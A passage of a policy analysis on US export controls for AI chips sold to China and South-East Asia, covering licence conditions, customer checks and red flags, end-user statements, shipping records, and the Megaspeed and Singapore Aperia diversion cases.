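The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do most to check the first three. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and it chooses its own sample. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. The volume limit caps the total processing performance of a given chip sent to China at half the total sold for use in the United States since the chip came out. If American customers have received 2 million H200s, Chinese customers can have 1 million. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the limit would allow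 just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

The factory condition is harder to check. Nvidia can document which production slots it has booked, but BIS would have to rely heavily on the company's own planning documents to judge whether a factory would otherwise have used a slot for an American order.

The remaining conditions depend on what a company in China does after the chips arrive. Its assurances go first to the exporter, which has an interest in the sale, and then to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Tang and Tran expect the conditions to be hard to audit, because a recipient can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits. They add that China's military-civil fusion policy blurs the line between civilian and military use, so even an honest description of the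 customer may not show whether the chips will have a military use. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but it doesn't name any.

Timing is another weakness. An applicant can qualify for case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification later, as long as it arrives before export. The published terms don't require a buyer in China to report its inventory regularly after export, though BIS could add this requirement to an individual licence. By contrast, a trusted data centre in a country that the United States considers suitable has to account for its stock twice a year.

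There may be a practical reason for this. Tang and Tran argue that tighter customer checks raise counter-intelligence worries for the buyer's government and strengthen its case for relying on domestic chips. Sending the US Commerce Department a list of Tencent's servers every six months would surely do both. But if China would refuse terms that BIS could check, the United States still has to decide whether to sell chips without a way to check compliance.

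Because of the laboratory test, H200s made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on the way to China, which also allows the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff, as Tang and Tran describe. The chips' departure generates a US export filing, which BIS can compare with the licence to see how many of the approved chips went out. BIS couldn't do this in the same way for a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

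### The cost of asking for more licences

Official estimates of the paperwork are very small. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the H200 policy to bring 100 more applications a year and estimated that a standard application takes 29.7 minutes. That would come to about 50 hours a year, although BIS gives a total of 28.3. Either figure might be right for filling in the form, but neither can plausibly include collecting evidence on American orders, factory capacity, the recipient's security and its remote users.

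Delay probably costs more. Suppose a data centre orders $300 million of chips that will be obsolete in five years. If a licence takes three months, the buyer loses a twentieth of the chips' useful life, worth about $15 million on a simple calculation, and may be paying for an empty building meanwhile. A buyer who can't predict the decision may choose a supplier that needs no US permission. Each application also takes officials' time in several departments, and BIS has few people to spare. The exclusion for American-owned buyers should reduce this work considerably, since American cloud companies are among the largest buyers of these chips.

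What the government gains from requiring a licence depends on the buyer. A careless reseller may give up when it has to name the final customer, but a competent smuggler will submit a convincing plan. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips, ran real data centres and could presumably have described them well in an application. A licence requirement might not have stopped its purchases, but it would have given BIS a declared site and quantity for each purchase. With a reporting condition, BIS could also have asked about any missing chips much earlier.

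BIS could get much of that information without making anyone wait. Monthly reports on American-owned buyers already work this way, and the notification system that CNAS proposed would cover every export and change of owner. A licence also lets BIS refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. That is worth the extra delay if reviewers often catch bad sales that the seller's own checks would have missed. No public figures show how often they do, and by early December 2026 the five-country requirement was less than three weeks old. Reports seem better than licences where the risk is low, provided the seller has correctly identified the buyer.

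## Finding out who the buyer is

A seller normally learns who a buyer is before the government does. Even on a licence application, the seller provides the end user's name, which it usually got from the buyer. Exporters call their checks on buyers "know-your-customer" checks, a term borrowed from banks' checks on account holders. A thorough check covers who the buyer is, who owns it and whether its order makes sense. In practice, according to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters mostly collect documents to satisfy themselves that the buyer isn't a front for a restricted company.

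### The steps of the check

The seller begins with the buyer's full legal name, registration number and address. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) also tells sellers to look at a new customer's date of incorporation and suggests asking for a copy of its business licence. These documents prove that the company exists but not that it does any business, because registering a company is cheap and quick in most countries.

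The seller next asks for the buyer's parent companies, large shareholders, directors and *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately control the company or profit from it, whether or not the share register names them. It traces ownership up to the ultimate parent and finds out where that company has its headquarters. Suppose a Malaysian buyer belongs to a Singaporean holding company, which belongs to a company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to one in Hangzhou. The Malaysian register may show only the Singaporean shareholder. To find the Chinese parent, the seller also needs records from the other places, and the public can see very little of those in the Cayman Islands.

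The seller then screens all the names against US government lists. The best known is BIS's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy without one. Other lists cover people under sanctions, military end users and companies whose details BIS has been unable to verify. Software can check the names in seconds, but it finds only those already listed, so it misses a shell company set up last month. BIS therefore wants sellers to look for links to listed companies as well, such as a shared address. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, which contains the standing red flags, also includes new customers that share senior managers with a listed company.

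In September 2025 BIS added a harder duty for sellers that knew a foreign buyer had a listed owner. They would have to work out the size of that owner's stake or, if they couldn't, obtain any licence required. Six weeks later BIS suspended the duty until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

After the names, the seller looks at the buyer's line of business. BIS's example of a mismatch is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The AI chip trade has produced stranger ones. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. (Moonshot disputes the filings.)

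The last check is whether the data centre can run the servers ordered. BIS tells sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that it has the necessary infrastructure, and recommends a site visit or an independent auditor to confirm it. This check needs the least cooperation from the buyer, since a seller can estimate the servers' power demand from a data sheet. In the Super Micro case, servers worth about $2.5 billion or more reportedly went to OBON, a company in Bangkok. According to Grunewald, they would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. A seller who knew those two figures should have asked OBON where it would run the servers.

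Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough identity and ownership checks as moderately effective. They rate line-of-business checks as weak on their own, because a smuggler can buy a company whose business would justify the order. These ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on tests. They also point out that the check works only before export. The buyer's ownership can change after that.

### What the law counts as knowledge

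BIS lets a seller rely on what the customer says, without verifying it, unless the seller has received suspicious information or a specific rule requires more. The seller has a duty to inquire once there is a red flag, such as a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item, a buyer who turns down routine installation, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The seller must then ask about the end use, end user or destination and reconsider everything it has learned. If the red flag has a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.

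A seller that goes ahead without an explanation may be treated as having had "knowledge" of a violation, a term on which several of the export rules depend. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. According to a commentary published by NYU, US anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988.

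If an engineer working for the buyer mentions to a salesman that the racks are for "the Shenzhen site", the seller can be liable even if the salesman tells nobody, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. If a manager had told the sales team to discourage customers from discussing where the goods were going, BIS would call that self-blinding and usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

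There is a reasonable case for not requiring more, since an exporter can't search a customer's premises or demand its bank records, and most exports are ordinary goods for ordinary buyers. But the rule favours a buyer who prepares well, because documents that look in order raise no red flags, and the exporter then has no duty to investigate further.

The words "high probability" leave another gap. A seller might think that each of its ten customers has a one in five chance of diverting its chips. It should then expect two of them to do so, yet it arguably doesn't "know" that any particular one will. The seller had to inquire if red flags prompted its suspicion, but its duty is much less clear if the suspicion came only from a general sense of how the trade works in the customers' region.

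### Red flags for AI chips

The May 2025 guidance gave sellers eleven further red flags for this trade. Several are signs that the buyer may not be a real business, such as almost no online presence, a delivery address that is a virtual office, or a large order going to somebody's home. Others concern data centres that can't confirm they have enough power and cooling, and cloud providers that can't confirm their users aren't headquartered in China.

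Some of these signs are much more useful than others. The first on BIS's list is a customer that had never received advanced AI chips before October 2022. That describes many smuggling fronts, but also much of the AI cloud industry, which grew up after that date. Take a hypothetical seller with 1,000 new customers, 20 of whom are diverting chips. If this flag applies to all 20 and to 700 of the honest customers, fewer than 3% of flagged customers are diverters. The seller then asks the flagged customers to prove that they have enough electricity to run the chips, and 12 diverters and 20 honest customers fail. More than a third of those 32 are diverters. A seller therefore can't simply refuse every flagged customer, and it should put most of its effort into questions that an honest buyer can easily answer.

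BIS also singled out data centres of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny, because they could provide many chips for training Chinese companies' models. Ten megawatts is enough to power around 8,000 H100s, excluding cooling. The remote-access rule of November 2026 starts to apply at about 760 H100s, which need less than one megawatt. A seller that still looks closely only at sites of 10 megawatts or more would miss many smaller ones that could now need a licence.

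Much of the guidance is voluntary. BIS presented the longer list of information to collect as suggestions, and said it didn't mean to replace the customer certifications that some companies already used. Ignoring the advice doesn't itself break the law, but a company that does so may find it harder to argue later that it had no reason to be suspicious.

### The headquarters test

For a buyer outside China, the most important fact is often where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If either is headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, the seller needs a licence wherever the chips are going, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in guidance in May 2026.

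According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, some Chinese companies used the year of doubt before that guidance to buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and one source told the *South China Morning Post* that the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands. A single unnamed source is weak evidence for so large a number. Sellers should be able to help check it, because the May 2025 guidance had already made it a red flag if a seller couldn't determine where a customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters. A careful seller would therefore have had that information on file, even while it doubted that the law required a licence.

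BIS said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres could go on using, storing and servicing chips already delivered, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations. It didn't define "bona fide", so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that bought servers without a licence in 2025 can't be sure that the phrase covers it, and neither can the firm that repairs those servers.

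Since November 2026, the test has also been used to exempt American-owned buyers in the five newly controlled countries from the licence requirement. A seller that mistakes the parent company for an American one may therefore report a sale without getting the licence it needed.

### Liability along the supply chain

A chip often has several owners before anyone switches it on. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many go to server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Gigabyte. Some of those servers then pass through one of a few large distributors to one of the many resellers around the world.

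Each company checks the company it sells to. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the goods on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. The reseller is liable for its own sales, but it may be a small firm in a country that won't extradite its director. It can therefore be harder to punish than Nvidia or the server makers, which have more money and better records.

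A recent case shows how little each company in a supply chain can know about where chips end up. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, found in China, back to Gigabyte. Gigabyte said it had sent the server to Malaysia (*Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, TechSpot, 2026). Both accounts could be true, in which case Nvidia could show a lawful sale to Gigabyte and Gigabyte could show a shipment to Malaysia, but neither record would show how the server got to Shanghai.

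The sellers in such a chain can all comply with the law. Nvidia asks the server maker who its customer is, and the server maker names a distributor. The distributor names a reseller, and the reseller names a cloud company with a real office and a signed end-user statement. If nobody sees a red flag, each seller may rely on the answer it received. When the cloud company sells the servers a year later, none of the four sellers is required to find out about the sale.

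BIS has narrowed this gap a little. It treats uncertainty about the ultimate owner as a red flag, especially for advanced computing items and other goods where the seller would typically know the owner. A request to install or service equipment is also a red flag if the customer probably never had the licence it needed. Large AI systems often need expert support, so these requests give the manufacturer a second chance to check who has the equipment. Smugglers can avoid this check by hiring engineers who don't work for Nvidia or its partners.

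### Megaspeed and its owners

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips make up a large part of Epoch AI's diversion list, is the most important test of these checks. This is because it was a very large customer of a company with ample resources to investigate it. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, led by the Justice Department, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But most of the other claims in this table come from press reports that Grunewald collected.

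| Claim | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation | Documented; US authorities confirm it |
| Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025 | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral | Reported by the *Financial Times* |
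| Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of the chips | Reported |
| Some of the chips went to China | Alleged; US officials suspect it, and Megaspeed categorically denies it |
| Nvidia has since found the rest | Asserted by Nvidia, without a published count for the extra warehouses |

Megaspeed rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

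When reporters from *The New York Times* visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were in China. C4ADS studied the company's ownership and found a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. This finding doesn't prove that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company or that it needed a licence.

The reported loan shows a weakness in the test. Grunewald remarks that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips, but a lender isn't a parent company, even if it is also the main customer and can seize the business when the borrower defaults. A seller could trace every share in a company like this, correctly conclude that its parent wasn't Chinese, and still miss the firm with the most influence over it. Asking who financed the purchase would have revealed the loan, but BIS's checklist, which covers owners and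 headquarters in detail, has no question about lenders.

Several of the May 2025 red flags would have applied to Megaspeed. It was a new buyer with a tiny office for its spending, and it couldn't have confirmed that its users weren't Chinese. But BIS published that list only weeks before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. For the earlier sales, the fair comparison is with the older red flags, which include a customer with little or no business background. Grunewald finds it puzzling that Nvidia sold to Megaspeed at all and made it an official Cloud Partner so quickly. That status works as a public stamp of approval, so a server maker further down the chain could easily have taken it as a sign that somebody had already done the checking. (The head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first Cloud Partners in the region, is on trial or awaiting it in Singapore over an alleged smuggling operation,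 and has pleaded not guilty.)

### What Nvidia checked

The Commerce and Justice Departments trace their inquiry to suspicious activity in 2024, according to News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026). Nvidia heard of official interest that year. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed late in 2024, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reported. In May 2025, BIS asked for a much broader set of sales records, and Huang said publicly that same month that there was no evidence of any diversion.

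Huang told senators that Nvidia first became suspicious during a site visit, when Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Teter then put the company on a no-ship list, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). US authorities say Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed ended in June 2025. If events happened as Huang described, Nvidia did what BIS recommends when a seller can't explain a red flag. Nvidia's conduct in the months before is harder to judge. Sales apparently continued for about half a year after a request for records, which doesn't prove that a customer has done anything wrong but is a good reason to ask that customer some questions.

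Deliveries continued despite the no-ship list. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Some may have already been in transit, or in servers that other manufacturers had built from chips bought earlier. Import figures alone don't establish which, but they suggest that a customer could still get Nvidia chips through someone else after Nvidia cut it off.

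In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips and couldn't find 50,000 of them. They were worth about $1.7 billion at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, roughly $34,000 a chip. Nvidia later said that nearly all of them were in other warehouses, and Huang has said that the company "counted every one".

If so, it is unclear why Megaspeed would keep so many chips in a warehouse. A company that rents out computing power earns nothing from stored chips, and they lose value every month. Megaspeed might have been waiting for delayed buildings or power connections, which are common problems. But a customer that leaves a large part of its stock in boxes has bought far more than it can use, and the last step of a know-your-customer check is supposed to catch that before the sale.

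The published accounts of the audit also conflict. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of the eight have said that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. They may have hosted the servers under another company's name, the servers may have moved, or one of the accounts may be wrong. A list of serial numbers, with the place and date at which Nvidia saw each one, would let investigators find out. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the firm at the centre of the controversy, evidently Megaspeed, has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. This suggests that Nvidia's count was incomplete or that not everyone accepted it.

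### Huang's testimony and the independence of the check

Huang gave the committee his account on 3 December 2026. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," he wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Under questioning, he said he first became aware in 2025 that it might be. The two statements are compatible, since he could have known that diversion was possible without believing it was happening.

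They don't settle the legal question, though. A sincere denial of belief is evidence about positive knowledge, but investigators also have to consider whether people at Nvidia, including employees who never spoke to Huang, were aware of a high probability of diversion or avoided learning about it. Emails and visit reports from 2023 to 2025 would be much better evidence than Huang's memory. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all such records. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of having lied repeatedly to the public and to investors. Nvidia denies wrongdoing.

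The senators are also examining the government's role. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive (they aren't related). He says he never gave her confidential information. Still, employees may hesitate to report bad news about a customer if their chief executive is close to one of its managers. This is a reason to want a second opinion on Nvidia's audit, though it doesn't show that anyone held back.

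Nvidia also came close to speaking for its customer in Washington. Grunewald writes that after Singapore authorities detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer asked the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed what was going on, and that the Justice Department later took over the case. Stanciuc reports that the lawyer told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she had made out. A know-your-customer check should establish early on who really runs a company, but here the answer came from a supplier that had earned a great deal from Megaspeed.

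The seller would have that conflict of interest even without any relationship, because it loses revenue whenever its own check turns up a problem. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. These changes should make the company less likely to overlook a warning from a site visit, but the compliance officer will still work for the company that makes the sale.

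## What a buyer's written commitment proves

A buyer that passes the seller's checks may still plan to resell the chips. Sellers therefore often ask for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the chips, where and for what. The statement is weak evidence of where the chips will go, but if the buyer sends them elsewhere, prosecutors can charge the buyer with a specific lie.

### What the buyer signs

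BIS's standard form for this commitment is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. The ultimate consignee is the company abroad that will receive the goods, and the purchaser, often the same company, buys them. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, the signers describe what they will do with the goods and in which country, the nature of their business, and how long they have dealt with the exporter. They promise not to resell or re-export the goods to a country that the exporter has told them is prohibited, or to anyone they have reason to believe would divert them. They also acknowledge that a false statement can lead to a fine, prison or exclusion from US exports.

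BIS evidently wrote the form with other goods in mind. Its ready-made options suit a buyer who will use the item in a factory, build it into a larger product, or resell it. A company that rents out computing power has to describe its use in its own words, and "we will provide cloud services" would be true whoever its customers are.

eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the signer to be an official who personally knows the facts, can bind the company and controls what happens to the goods. The official can't delegate signing to an agent, which makes it harder for the company to blame a junior employee later. If the facts or the company's intentions change, the buyer must promptly send the exporter a new statement. But the exporter learns of the change only if the buyer reports it, and one statement can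 support licence applications for up to four years.

Outside China, BIS requires this document only for licence applications that include certain major defence equipment, although it can demand it in other cases. Applications for China generally need a different document, issued by China's Ministry of Commerce. The requirement doesn't arise if a sale needs no licence, because there is no application. For most sales of H100s in South-East Asia before November 2026, the seller therefore decided whether to ask the buyer to sign anything. BIS's May 2025 guidance did recommend end-use and end-user certifications, among other checks, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule*.

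The seller can use the sales contract to forbid resale without its consent, name the data centre where the servers must stay, and reserve a right to inspect them. Naming the site makes the promise much easier to check because an inspector has an address to visit. If the contract includes a right to inspect, a refusal to open boxes, like the one Nvidia's staff reportedly met at Megaspeed, is itself a breach. These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, so if the buyer sells the servers to a company that never signed, the seller can sue the buyer but may have no contractual claim against the new owner.

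### How much a signature changes the odds

A signature is informative only if honest buyers are much more likely to sign than dishonest ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of buyers intend to divert their chips, and that 99 per cent of honest buyers and 95 per cent of diverting buyers sign. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 buyers, 891 honest ones and 95 diverters sign:

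95 ÷ (95 + 891) ≈ 9.6%

The signature lowers the probability of diversion from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. A refusal would raise it to 36 per cent, since 5 of the 14 buyers who refuse are diverters. But the seller rarely gets a refusal, because a diverter loses almost nothing by signing.

The table shows how the result changes if signing becomes riskier or the seller asks for something harder to fake. The figures are again illustrative.

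| What the seller asks for | Honest buyers who comply | Diverting buyers who comply | Chance that a complying buyer is a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature | 99% | 95% | 9.6% |
| A signature that carries a real risk of prosecution | 99% | 50% | 5.3% |
| A signature, and confirmation from the named data centre that it has room and power for the servers | 90% | 30% | 3.6% |

The improvement in the last row comes from a fact that someone else can confirm. The seller can't check "the servers are for our own use" on the day of the sale, but if the buyer writes "the servers will stand in this building", the seller can telephone the building's operator. Some honest buyers can't make the second commitment, perhaps because they haven't yet chosen a site.

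The middle row depends on whether the signer fears being caught. A penalty won't deter a director who lives in a country that won't extradite, or a shell company with no assets. A seller can make deterrence more likely by requiring a signature from a parent company with assets to lose, or from an official who lives where a court can reach them.

### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs restated in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Breaking the US chip rules is therefore not in itself a crime there, but lying to a supplier can be. In February 2025 the police charged three men with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison per charge.

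Two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia group, a Singaporean cloud business. The police charged the group's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), the three told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. One charge from March 2025 concerned an assurance to Super Micro that only the authorised consignee or end users would receive the goods, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. This assurance is close to the promise in BIS's standard statement.

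The third man, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. He allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that it would hold the servers and lease them to other companies.

In November 2026 the police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that he was a senior officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. He faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by those companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Five people and six companies now face charges, all unproven. The Edge Singapore reported in July that Aperia denies wrongdoing.

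Prosecutors can show that Aperia wasn't the end user largely from records of its sales to other companies, without finding the servers. They must also show dishonesty, and a company that meant to keep its servers and later sold them has a better defence than one that already had a customer waiting. If prosecutors prove all 41 sales, it will be hard to believe that Aperia meant to keep the servers and then changed its mind.

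The Megaspeed investigation, which began in the same month, has gone less well. It concerns servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the police couldn't settle this from declarations made in Singapore and needed records from the servers' countries of origin and destination. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought little help. (This is Singapore's side of the story.)

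In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish an offence by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. Six other people remain under investigation, and none has been in Singapore since it began. The US put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, and Singapore's prime minister said the next day that the inquiry would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

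The difference between the two cases suggests that a seller should include two promises in a buyer's commitment. The first, "We will be the end user and won't sell the servers," is one that a local court can test against local sales records. The second, "The servers won't go to China," is closer to what the US government cares about, but proving it false may take evidence from three countries.

Neither case is evidence that such statements prevent diversion. If the charges against Aperia are true, three large suppliers accepted false assurances over fifteen months. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that the inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off. The suppliers' own paperwork apparently didn't prompt it. The potential gains were also large. The police allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. Someone who expects to make that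 much may accept a small risk of a long prison sentence.

### Comparing the declared use with the business

A seller can test a customer's statement by asking whether the declared use makes sense for that company. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the customer declares its line of business, the computing work it plans to do and the regions where it will do that work. An auditor compares this declaration with company registers and, where they exist, annual reports and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald would use auditors with local expertise, because some registers are difficult to consult and a customer can falsify the copies it hands over.

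The two sellers' customers in the Singapore case show what this check might catch. Luxuriate Your Life allegedly claimed to lease servers, so an auditor could have asked for its earlier leases and the names of its customers. Aperia was a cloud business, so buying servers was normal for it. The alleged lie was about who would keep the servers, and comparing the purchase with Aperia's line of business would not have exposed that.

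A buyer's financial accounts are probably more useful than its description in a company register, since a description such as "information technology services" is consistent with almost any order. If a company with yearly revenue of $5 million orders $200 million of servers, the seller can ask who is paying for them.

A cross-check that looks for orders too large for the business will also miss dangerous uses that need few chips, such as some weapons research. A research institute could order a modest cluster that suits its published work and use it for something else. Avellar and Grunewald consider the check weak on its own and recommend it for customers in places with little diversion, or alongside other checks. However, it is cheap, and it forces a front company to build a plausible business before placing a large order.

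### Promises by governments

The same questions apply to governments' assurances about chips: would a government that meant to tolerate diversion have made the same promise, can anyone check whether it keeps the promise, and what happens if it doesn't?

Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance US AI chips in transit through the country would require a permit. Anyone planning such a shipment has to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Announcing the rule took little effort, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that chips have stopped leaving for China. The rule's legal effect is more substantial, because a smuggler who sends servers from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit breaks Malaysian law, and prosecutors don't first need to show that anyone lied to a supplier. The rule applies only to chips that leave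 or pass through the country, so it doesn't cover a resale inside Malaysia or a Chinese customer's remote use of a Malaysian data centre.

BIS evidently didn't consider Malaysia's permit rule sufficient, since it added its own licence requirement for the country sixteen months later. The number of permits Malaysia has granted and refused, and any prosecutions for shipping without one, would be better evidence of whether the rule works. Customs records could also help. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures covers 2024 and 2025 together, and the rule didn't exist for most of that time. If the gap stayed as wide in 2026, that would suggest the rule isn't working.

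The Gulf agreements involve fewer buyers and much larger sites. In May 2025, as part of an AI partnership with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department published few details of them. G42 is also developing what Avellar and Grunewald call an assurance framework, meant to make the use of computing power more transparent within Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

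These promises should be easier to check than those of a hundred small resellers, because inspectors would have only a few known data centres to visit. The companies also want more chips every year, so they have a lot to lose if Washington catches them cheating. The risk of losing future deliveries probably deters a government more than any court could, because suing a foreign state is difficult and BIS can stop issuing licences. But stopping deliveries would also hurt the American companies that sell the chips and build data centres in the Gulf. A Gulf government might reasonably expect Washington to overlook a small violation, especially if it involved who was renting the chips and no servers had been moved.

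## Following the chips through shipping and inventory records

Each company that sells, carries or stores a server makes a record of it, and an investigator can compare those records with what the buyer promised. The records are good evidence that a server was sent to a particular address, but much weaker evidence of where it is a year later.

### The papers for one consignment

Suppose a Californian server maker is licensed to sell 50 servers, each with eight H100s, to a Malaysian cloud company, and flies them to the buyer's data centre in Johor. The sale produces at least seven records.

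| Record | Who makes it | Who keeps it | Can BIS get it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Buyer and seller | Yes, from the seller | Whether the seller shipped anything |
| Commercial invoice | Seller | Seller, buyer and freight forwarder | Yes, from the seller | What the buyer did with the goods |
| Electronic export filing | Exporter or its freight forwarder | US government and the filer | Yes, directly | Serial numbers, and anything after arrival |
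| Air waybill (for sea freight, a bill of lading) | Carrier or forwarder | Carrier, sender and recipient | Yes, from the sender or carrier | What is really in the boxes |
| Warehouse receipt | Warehouse or the buyer's staff | Warehouse and buyer | Usually only if they cooperate | Where the boxes went next |
| Serial-number list | Server maker | Server maker, and often the buyer | Yes, from the server maker | Where the chips are |
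| Data-centre inventory | Data centre's operator | Operator | Only if a rule or licence condition requires it, or the operator agrees | Whatever the operator chooses to omit |

The US government automatically receives only the export filing. Before the servers leave, the exporter or its forwarder enters the parties, goods, quantity, value and destination in the Automated Export System, which issues an Internal Transaction Number. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see these filings but the public can't. The number shows that the system accepted the filing, which could still contain a false description.

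The carrier knows when it collected the 50 boxes and when it handed them over, but it normally copies the sender's description of the goods. The weight on the waybill helps check that description. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 50 should weigh at least 6.5 tonnes. If the waybill shows 3 tonnes, somebody has made a mistake or the boxes don't contain what the invoice lists.

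The serial-number list connects the consignment to particular chips. An invoice may identify a server by the server's own serial number, and the server maker's list then shows which eight chips are inside. Without that list, an auditor can only compare totals, which would still match if someone had replaced 100 of the chips with older ones.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors pick a random sample of chips and trace each one through its paperwork, as certification schemes do for sustainable commodities. The auditor would first check that the licence covers the parties, quantities and destination, and then compare the licence with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's records. BIS already has the authority to do this, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

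Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, mainly because companies can forge documents. In The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, a source says smugglers doctor export papers and mislabel restricted products. But a forger has to make records from several companies agree, including some he doesn't control, so the check should still catch careless forgers.

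### How long companies must keep the papers

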